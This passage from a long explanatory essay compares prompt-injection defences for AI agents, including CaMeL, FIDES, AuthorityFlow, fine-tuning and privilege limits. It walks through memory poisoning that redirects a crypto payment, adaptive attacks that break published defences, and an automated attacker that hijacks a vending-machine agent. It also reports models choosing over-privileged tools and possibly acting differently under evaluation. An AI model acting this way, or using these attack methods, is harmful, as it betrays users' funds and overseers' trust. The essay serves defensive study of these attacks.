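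Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce unnecessary privilege. AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, greatly reduced harmful behaviour in two small models, but the rate of unnecessary privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. A model apparently needs separate training to avoid unnecessary privilege.

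Yang and colleagues therefore trained three small Qwen models on it directly. They first fine-tuned the models on 1,994 worked examples in which the agent compares the tools' permissions and retries after a temporary error, then used reinforcement learning on 1,199 further prompts. An agent received a reward of 1 if it finished with low-privilege tools, 0.3 if it tried all of those before turning to a stronger one, and −1 if it turned to a stronger one too soon, with small adjustments for length.

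Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models' rates ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and all three models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. A security instruction in the prompt was less effective, especially once tools began to fail.

A developer who knows that a task never needs the stronger tools should remove them, which would reduce the rate to zero. The training is more useful when the agent occasionally needs one of those tools and nobody can predict when. The training would not have prevented the redirected payment in the ElizaOS demonstration, because the user had asked for a transfer and the transfer tool was the right one.

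## Can a finer limit stop a corrupted but permitted call?

A limit can stop the redirected ElizaOS payment only if it checks the value the attacker changed. Suppose a user authorized to spend from the agent's wallet asks the agent to send 0.001 ETH to address A, but a false record in the agent's memory leads the model to write address B. The payment software then receives `transfer(recipient=B, amount=0.001)` instead of `transfer(recipient=A, amount=0.001)`. The user, the operation and the amount are all correct.

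### One transfer and six limits

| Limit | What the check examines | Transfer to B | Honest payments it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation allow list | The operation | Allowed | None, if the list includes transfers |
| Role check | The user and the operation | Allowed | Payments requested by anyone without the role |
| Spending cap | The amount, and often the running total | Allowed | Payments above the cap |
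| Approved recipients | The recipient | Blocked, unless B is on the list | First payments to anyone new |
| Confirmation | A person reads the recipient and amount | Blocked, if the person notices | None, but every payment waits for an answer |
| Recipient must come from the request | The recipient and the user's message | Blocked | Payments to an address the user didn't type |

An allow list of operations can keep the agent from doing other things with the wallet, but it has to include transfers, or the user can't pay anyone.

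A role check has the same weakness, however well it identifies the user. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an unusually strict check, in which a gateway on a separate computer verifies a cryptographic signature on every user message and ties each tool call to the latest verified message. But Kodathala acknowledges that checking identity doesn't constrain an injection that acts under the real user's authority. To limit such an injection, the gateway relies on its rules about arguments and how often a tool may run.

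A spending cap would have to be below 0.001 ETH to block the transfer to B, and would then also block the transfer to A. A cap can still limit how much an attacker takes through repeated payments.

A list of approved recipients, which a developer could write in Progent, blocks B even if the attacker fully controls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. But such a list can't prevent a swap between two approved recipients. If the plumber and the landlord are both on it, a false memory could still lead the agent to send the plumber's money to the landlord.

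A confirmation screen handles new recipients better if it takes the address from the pending call and not from the model's description. The user has just typed A and can compare it with the address on the screen. But an Ethereum address has 42 characters, and people who approve many payments tend to stop reading closely.

The last limit in the table automates that comparison. Let $r$ be the recipient in the pending call and $\mathrm{addr}(p_t)$ the set of addresses in the user's current message $p_t$. The software allows the transfer only if

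$$r \in \mathrm{addr}(p_t).$$

A memory injection changes the stored history $h_t$ but not $p_t$, so the attacker can change $r$ but can't add B to the permitted set. Nobody has to maintain a list, and A can be an address the user has never paid before. The rule doesn't help a user who copies an address from a fraudulent website, because the request itself then contains the wrong address.

It also blocks "send Alice 0.001 ETH" and "pay the same address as last month", because neither message contains an address. To allow these payments, a developer has to accept recipients from a contact list or a past transaction but not from a stranger's message, so the software must track where each value came from.

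### How CaMeL follows a value to its source

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps this record. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 design, in which a privileged model plans the task and calls tools, while an isolated model reads the untrusted text. Willison recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that DeepMind's researchers found a flaw in his design. If the agent needs an email address from a document, planted text can make the isolated model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it.

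CaMeL adds checks on the data. Willison illustrates them with a reminder to a colleague whose address is in an email, and the plumber's invoice works the same way. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and their setting. From these it writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
email = search_email("plumber invoice")
account = ask_isolated_model("Find the account number", email)
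amount = ask_isolated_model("Find the amount due", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

The privileged model writes the word `account` without access to the number it will stand for. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At the second line, the isolated model reads the email and returns an account number in a fixed format. A doctored invoice can make this number wrong but can't add a line to the program.

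The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `account` carries the tag of an untrusted email. (CaMeL's developers call the tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tokens they describe data and don't authorise whoever holds them.)

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". For example, a policy could permit `send_money` only if the recipient comes from a trusted source. According to Willison, the software can send to a known, trusted address without interruption and ask the user to approve an unknown one.

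The request to send 0.001 ETH to address A needs only a one-line program, with A written into it. The false memory never reaches the privileged model, so the money goes to A. This is better than what any limit in the table can do, which is at most to refuse the corrupted call and leave the user to try again. But it depends on the developer treating stored history as untrusted data. If the agent loads its memory into the privileged model's context, as ElizaOS did with its only model, the false record can change the program.

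Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL with a check that runs before the program does. It converts the program into a diagram of every path the agent could take and tests rules against all of them. One of their rules for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data has influenced. Under this rule, CaMeLoT would reject the invoice program before the agent opened the email. Rejecting it that early saves time, but it also shows that the rule can't tell an honest invoice from a forged one, because it checks only where the values came from.

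### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but can't create a new one.

This guarantee protects the choice of operations, but protecting their arguments depends on the policies. Without policies, the invoice program could follow its plan exactly and still pay an attacker.

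Reports of CaMeL's results on AgentDojo agree much more about security than about utility. CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" the benchmark, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, Progent let 24 attacks through and completed 59 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw is a competing system, and adapting CaMeL may have lowered its score. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's utility on banking tasks.

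CaMeL's developers write that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". Users still have to specify and update security policies, and frequent approval requests can tire them. *SoK* (2026) adds that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several individually permitted data flows can combine into a harmful one. The tags also have to persist through every step, but some didn't in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

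Information can also leak in ways that the tags don't cover. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so anyone who can read the site's access log learns the number. Garby and colleagues found a similar problem in how CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. These leaks threaten private data more than payments, and an attacker who can't write the program has limited control over them.

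A more serious gap appears when agents delegate work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted text in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans, but the coordinator's program inserted the summary into the sentence it passed to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

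A policy requiring a trusted recipient probably wouldn't have helped, because the notification agent had received the attacker's address as part of its trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the flaw, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

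### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data and checks policies before tool calls. Unlike CaMeL, which writes its whole program at the start, FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop and chooses each tool after the previous result, so it can adapt to what it finds.

The software hides untrusted results from the planning model to keep them from steering those choices. If a field in a tool result is less trusted than the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, so FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. The labels also record who may read each value, so a message based on two documents can go only to people with access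 to both.

Sometimes the planning model has to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can ask an isolated model that may answer only yes or no. A policy can then let the planner act on the answer, since a single bit cannot hold a planted instruction. The attacker may still be able to control whether the answer is yes or no.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies. The counts exclude cases they thought AgentDojo had misjudged. They labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company deploying an agent cannot know which fields future attacks will use, so the zero is better evidence that FIDES enforces its labels than that anyone can choose the right labels.

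FIDES completed 52.5% of ordinary banking tasks with its policies on, compared with 98.8% for the undefended agent and 37.5% for an ordinary agent under policy checks. Many of the failures were by design. In these tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file made the context too untrusted for the policies to allow a payment.

Replanning also takes more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems for agents that operate a computer's screen. CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while FIDES added 29.6 times because it sends the full history to the planning model at every step.

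### A benchmark of wrong arguments

AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces FactAuthBench, a benchmark for parameter poisoning, where the agent does what the user asked but with a value the attacker chose. It has 144 pairs of cases in AgentDojo's four settings. The cases in each pair share a user task, but only one includes attacker-controlled text, such as an email, a review or a transaction note. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the agent carries out.

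The AuthorityFlow defence is based on the observation that a source can be trustworthy for one purpose and not another. A hotel review might reasonably help an agent decide whether a hotel is quiet, but it shouldn't determine where the agent sends the deposit.

AuthorityFlow first divides tool results into passages by origin. It then uses the user's request, the tool descriptions and each passage's origin to decide which facts each passage may establish for this task, regardless of any authority the passage claims. It makes these decisions before it considers any proposed argument, so the attacker's value can't influence them.

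When the agent proposes a tool call, AuthorityFlow traces each argument back to the facts it depends on and the evidence for them. It accepts a fact $f$ with evidence $E$ only if

$$V(f) = S(E, f) \wedge \mathrm{Auth}(E, f) = 1.$$

$S$ is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and $\mathrm{Auth}$ is 1 if every source of that evidence has authority over the fact in this task. The call goes ahead only if both values are 1 for every fact behind its important arguments. In the ETH transfer, the false memory supports B as the recipient, so $S = 1$. But if only the user's message has authority over the recipient, $\mathrm{Auth} = 0$ and AuthorityFlow blocks the call.

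Wang and colleagues compared it with seven other defences. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Spotlighting marks that text as data. IPIGuard plans the sequence of tool calls in advance, while DRIFT also derives constraints on their arguments and checks for deviations. MELON and AttriGuard rerun the task under altered conditions to test whether outside text caused a call. CaMeL was run with its policies enabled. In the table, BU is benign utility, UA is utility under attack and ASR is the attack success rate.

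| Defence | ASR, Qwen3.6-27B | ASR, GPT-4o | BU, Qwen3.6-27B | BU, GPT-4o | UA, Qwen3.6-27B | UA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 57.64% | 90.28% | 81.94% | 3.47% | 27.78% |
| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 52.08% | 91.67% | 83.33% | 20.83% | 34.72% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 59.72% | 92.36% | 84.72% | 25.69% | 30.56% |
| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 67.36% | 70.83% | 81.94% | 16.67% | 20.14% |
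| AttriGuard | 73.61% | 46.53% | 86.11% | 76.39% | 14.58% | 34.03% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 43.06% | 86.81% | 79.17% | 2.78% | 25.00% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 37.50% | 86.11% | 79.86% | 44.44% | 36.81% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 2.08% | 43.75% | 39.58% | 29.17% | 26.39% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 5.56% | 82.64% | 73.61% | 27.08% | 20.83% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 5.56% | 84.72% | 75.00% | 58.33% | 60.42% |

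A finer limit can stop most corrupted calls. On Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded in 134 of 144 cases with no defence, 13 with AuthorityFlow and one with CaMeL. CaMeL completed only 63 of the 144 ordinary tasks, though, while AuthorityFlow completed 119. A bank might prefer CaMeL because it stops more attacks, but someone who wants help with routine errands probably wouldn't accept an agent that fails more than half the time.

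AuthorityFlow lost its advantage during an attack, completing 39 user tasks to CaMeL's 42. When it blocks a wrong recipient, the task still lacks the right one, so Wang and colleagues added a repair step that proposes a new value and repeats the check. This raised AuthorityFlow's total to 84.

Removing AuthorityFlow's check on sources raised the attack success rate from 9.03% to 62.50%, so checking only whether some text supports a value gives little protection. Removing the task-specific decisions about authority hardly changed the attack success rate, but benign utility fell from 82.64% to 59.72%. Many legitimate tasks apparently depend on using a source for one purpose when it would be unsafe to use it for another.

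AuthorityFlow isn't strictly a privilege restriction, because a language model makes many of its judgements. Ordinary software can block the call, but the model's verdict can be wrong, and an attacker might learn to mislead the model. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3.6-27B as the verifier, the attack success rate rose to 24.31% and benign utility fell to 62.50%. Wang and colleagues list resistance to more sophisticated attacks on the verifier as future work.

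Their results show that limits on arguments can work where limits on operations can't. But the researchers didn't compare those limits with a model fine-tuned to resist planted content, so the results don't show whether the limits work better than training.

### Who decides which source to trust?

The ETH transfer is an easy case because the user supplied the address. When the user says "pay the invoice", the account number has to come from outside the request, and someone has to decide which source may supply it.

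If the user has paid this plumber before, a developer can require the account number to match the saved payee record and let the invoice determine only the amount. A forged invoice could then inflate the bill but couldn't redirect the payment. This rule would stop the attacks in FactAuthBench in which the agent uses an attacker's account number even though a protected payee record contains the right one.

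A new plumber has no saved record, so the agent can't pay even a genuine bill unless the invoice has authority over the account number. If it does, a forged invoice passes both of AuthorityFlow's tests, because it supports the attacker's account number and comes from an authorised source. CaMeL's tags would correctly record that the number came from the email, but they can't show whether the email is genuine.

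Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a stricter rule, under which an agent may take an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take that action. For example, if Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report, the agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben are allowed to update the record. This rule suits a company whose employees already have defined permissions. It would block the invoice payment, though, because the plumber has no permission to spend the user's money. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also note that a permitted action can still have an unsafe recipient or amount.

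Their paper includes a short proof based on two runs in which the model receives exactly the same text and request. An authorised person wrote the document in the first run, and an attacker wrote it in the second. A defence that considers only the model's input must make the same decision both times, so it will either allow the attacker's action or block the legitimate one. Fine-tuning therefore cannot guarantee the right decision when the only difference is who wrote the text, but the surrounding software may have that information.

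The proof concerns guarantees, so a trained model could still be right most of the time, especially if a forged invoice contains other clues. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that software with only identities and permissions can't determine which of several authorised actions the user wants, so a useful agent needs the model's judgement for that. If an attacker has broken into the plumber's email account, the software's record of the sender is misleading as well.

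The user can make the decision about authority by confirming the account number, perhaps after phoning the plumber. A developer can make it in advance for common cases, such as registered suppliers. A model can also make it for each task, as in AuthorityFlow. This requires the least human effort but brings back the possibility that the model is wrong.

### When every argument is correct

Patlan and colleagues describe, but don't test, an attack on trading agents that needs no false argument. The attacker creates many fake accounts on X or Discord and uses them to praise a token, so an agent that follows market sentiment buys it at an inflated price. The attacker then sells, and the price collapses.

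Suppose the wallet's owner tells the agent to buy 0.1 ETH worth of a particular token if opinion on X turns positive. Fake accounts then post praise for the token, and the agent buys it. Because the owner chose the token, the amount and the condition, a rule that every argument must come from the request would allow the purchase, and a confirmation screen would show what the owner had asked for.

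CaMeL's guarantee would hold as well. The plan would already contain a branch for positive sentiment, and the guarantee allows untrusted data to determine which branch the agent follows. In FIDES, the isolated model would reduce the posts to a yes or a no, and the attacker would have made the answer yes. AuthorityFlow would find that the posts support the conclusion and that the owner gave them authority over it. A stricter policy could forbid any purchase that depends on untrusted posts, but then the agent could not do this task.

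Training the model to resist planted instructions might not help either, because the posts need not contain any. A better model might notice that the accounts were new or that their posts were suspiciously similar in wording, but if the attacker had disguised them well, a careful human trader could make the same mistake. A spending cap did nothing to stop the transfer to B, but here it would at least limit the owner's loss.

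## Does a fine-tuned model hold against an attacker who adapts?

Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to resist false memories, and 2 of 121 prewritten attacks (1.7%) still succeeded against it. But an attacker who wants the plumber's £240 would reword the forged record and try again.

A high score on a fixed test means less when an attacker chooses the inputs. In most uses of machine learning, future inputs will resemble the test, so a program that reads 98% of handwritten postcodes correctly will probably go on doing so. But an attacker will look for the 2% that the program gets wrong.

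OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 out of 1 on a set of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, according to the security company NeuralTrust. But when OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, wrote new indirect injections against the same model, 3.77% of them succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

### From one attempt to a hundred

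Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1.7% and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.017)^{100} = 1 - 0.983^{100} \approx 0.82,$$

or about 82%. Real attempts aren't independent, for two reasons that pull in opposite directions.

One is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the two attacks that beat the fine-tuned model always work and the other 119 never do. The average is still 1.7%, but an attacker who sends one of the 119 a hundred times gets nothing. If $q$ is the chance of success in a given situation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over situations, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

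$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^n\big] \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[q]\big)^n.$$

The two sides are equal for $n > 1$ only if every situation is equally easy. So 82% is an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats the same attack.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, fit this pattern. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and approached 100% long before the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

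The other reason is that attackers learn, which raises $q$ from one attempt to the next. They can also practise where the victim won't notice. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, and let it test attacks on a close simulation, so none of the practice would have appeared in a log of failed tool calls on the real machine. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

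### Twelve defences and attackers who knew them

The broadest test of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They took 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one.

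Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes planted text, scores the target's response, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to produce the next batch. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best candidates. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the scores also update the weights of the model that writes the text. A third method uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the text would affect the target's output. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

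The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and considered three levels of access: to the complete model, to its output probabilities, and to its answers alone. When they attacked detectors, the search attack had access to the detector's confidence that each text was malicious.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
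| Wording of the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | DataSentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

(RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get harmful output.)

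The Meta-SecAlign result matters most here because it comes from AgentDojo, where agents use tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against this defence, and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. In the simpler StruQ test, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase, and usually did so by imitating instructions from the system's operator. StruQ's front end deletes forged markers, but it can't filter out wording that sounds authoritative.

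An attacker can sometimes beat a defence without knowing how it works. MELON runs each task twice with different requests, and the search attack beat it 76% of the time without any information about that check. With full knowledge of MELON, the attack generated text that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

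Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their search could try many versions of an attack and learn from the results, so the 96% doesn't mean that a single doctored invoice would fool Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. They also caution against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks.

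### Attacks that use the model's internals

An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can use gradients to see which words in the planted text to change. The best-known method, GCG, takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, so it queries the model 256,000 times to find a string of 20 tokens.

The StruQ and SecAlign papers tested both defences this way. In the SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues report that optimised attacks succeeded against two undefended models 89% and 97% of the time, and that SecAlign cut the success rates to less than a quarter of StruQ's. They took this as a hint that secure models might be possible. The earlier StruQ paper was more cautious. Chen and colleagues also attacked StruQ with TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the planted text, and 68% of the resulting texts were close in meaning to the user's instruction. This helps explain why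 StruQ is vulnerable, because its training used planted instructions chosen without regard to the task, which gave the model little practice with instructions that seemed to fit the task.

Outside researchers then looked for weaknesses. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the original success rates came mainly from tests of one planted instruction, to print a particular phrase. It retests both defences on a wider range of tasks and with attacks adapted to them, and concludes that a sound evaluation needs such attacks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents an attack designed around the defended models' internal architecture.

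These papers also give very different success rates for GCG against StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* reports about 60%, while *A Critical Evaluation* cites a result of 4%. Differences in the underlying model probably explain much of the gap. If developers expect attackers to have complete access, Chen and colleagues advise applying SecAlign to a model that already follows instructions, because such models resist optimised attacks better.

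*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes an attacker with even more access. Fine-tuning produces a series of intermediate models, or checkpoints, and the early ones keep much of the original vulnerability. An attacker who has these checkpoints can find text that works on an early one and adjust it for later, more resistant ones, which is easier than attacking the finished model from scratch.

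Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, so a company that builds an agent on one should expect attackers to have complete access. Few outsiders would have the checkpoints, though a developer could use them to audit its own model. The weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, and OpenAI counts access to its own models' internals as an advantage over attackers. But secrecy wouldn't have protected Meta-SecAlign from the search attack, because that attack doesn't need gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

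### How current models score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other test came from Gray Swan, a security company whose arenas invite people to hijack AI agents. Its 1,810 attacks were selected from arenas held between January and April 2026 and targeted agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With safeguards on, an estimated 8.5% of scenarios had at least one successful attack on Astra in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

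The contestants wrote those attacks months before Astra's release in September, so the 8.5% measures how well old attacks carry over to a new model. Contestants who could study Astra's responses might do better.

Most ChatGPT users get smaller models. Bao Yilong (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, GPT-6 Sol, for paying users, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, and GPT-6 Luna, for free users, resisted 95.80%. If OpenAI used the same test for Astra, attacks succeeded 20 times as often on Luna as on Astra.

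OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found it had become less resistant to jailbreaks, though this doesn't show that it became less resistant to planted text. He also notes that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. That makes good scores harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may be more careful during the test than in real use.

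Anthropic tests several kinds of agent against an adaptive attacker. For agents that operate a web browser, VentureBeat gives per-attempt success rates from Anthropic's May 2026 system card. Without safeguards, and with the models reasoning before they acted, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from the safeguards Anthropic had added around the model, and a developer who uses the same model without them wouldn't get that protection.

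Coding agents did much better. In a test with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark.

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, tests newer models from several companies on the same tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor based the planted attacks on ones its researchers found in real systems, and ran each model five times per case at medium reasoning effort.

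| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The intervals for neighbouring models at the top overlap, so their exact order means little. The gap between those models and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance, and a developer could reduce the risk considerably just by choosing a different model. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and gains from showing that the attacks work, but its results, like Gray Swan's, show that Astra is much harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

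### The reply from supporters of training

Supporters of training can point out that *The Attacker Moves Second* broke models trained in an older way. StruQ and SecAlign train models on simple attacks that developers prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues write that, in image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when developers kept searching for new attacks as the model trained. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red in this way, so the 96% result against Meta-SecAlign is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. But even in image recognition, the training protected only against the kinds of attack that the search explored.

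The trend also favours them. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct attack that imitates the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower failure rates also force attackers to make more attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 for an even chance of success at GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 3.77%, and about 330 at Astra's 0.21%. An attacker who has to get 330 emails past a spam filter may give up or be caught.

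Part of that gain may come from familiarity, since OpenAI both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red, but the outside tests suggest that much of it is real. Newer models don't always resist attacks better, however. On OpenAI's older test of known attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from GPT-5.4's 0.998, and on FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3.

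Automated attackers are also improving. OpenAI reproduced an earlier public arena and compared GPT-Red with the human contestants, all attacking GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Only months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found people more effective than their automated search. A model that withstands human attackers may therefore still fall to a trained one. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but other researchers have trained an attacker of their own, MemGhost, the small model that writes emails to plant false memories.

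### Restrictions under the same test

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was a privilege restriction, so their results don't show that restrictions would survive the same attacks. Supporters of training can fairly ask that restrictions be tested the same way, by attackers who know the rules and have time to study them.

Attackers who adapt to a trained model mainly change the wording of their attacks. Wording has no effect on a rule in ordinary code, so against such a rule they would instead change their goal to something harmful that the rule permits. For example, if the rule lets an agent pay a plumber's bills, a dishonest plumber could send an inflated one.

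Benchmarks with fixed attack goals don't test how a defense holds up against an attacker who adapts. AgentDojo's attacker always pursues the same few goals, so a 0% attack success rate for a restriction can be misleading in much the same way as Meta-SecAlign's 2%. The evidence for CaMeL goes beyond its benchmark score, because its separation of planning from outside data rules out whole classes of attack by design. But that guarantee doesn't cover every harmful use of a permitted tool call.

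In its attack on the vending machine, GPT-Red found the most harmful price the system permitted, which was the minimum of fifty cents. The limit kept the agent from giving the item away, but the owner of an expensive item would still lose most of its value. A separate minimum price for each product would have helped much more, and a rule that only the customer who placed an order may cancel it would have stopped the third attack.

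Researchers have also designed attacks against particular restrictions. Progent held up well when Shi and colleagues attacked its policy updates, but they were testing their own system, and developers rarely do that as hard as a determined attacker would. Other researchers had more success. The forged data that Choi and colleagues planted got past Progent and CaMeL's normal mode in more than a fifth of cases, though never past CaMeL's strict mode. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the gap between agents that each ran CaMeL, and Ayush Paul found the gap in Claude's page-fetching rule.

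A gap in a rule can be worse than a weakness in a trained model, because an attacker who finds the gap may be able to use it every time. But a gap is also easier to close permanently, as Anthropic did with the one Paul found. OpenAI, by contrast, has trained several generations of models against the attack that imitates a model's reasoning, and the attack still sometimes worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

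## What each defence costs in usefulness and human effort

Restricting privileges and fine-tuning the model usually create work for different people. Under privilege restriction, the developer who deploys the agent writes the rules and has to find and close each gap in them, while users put up with blocked tasks and requests for approval. Under fine-tuning, the company that controls the model's weights pays for the data and computing power, and has to train each new model against the latest attacks. Users are affected here too, whenever the trained model refuses a harmless request.

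### Requests that people approve without reading

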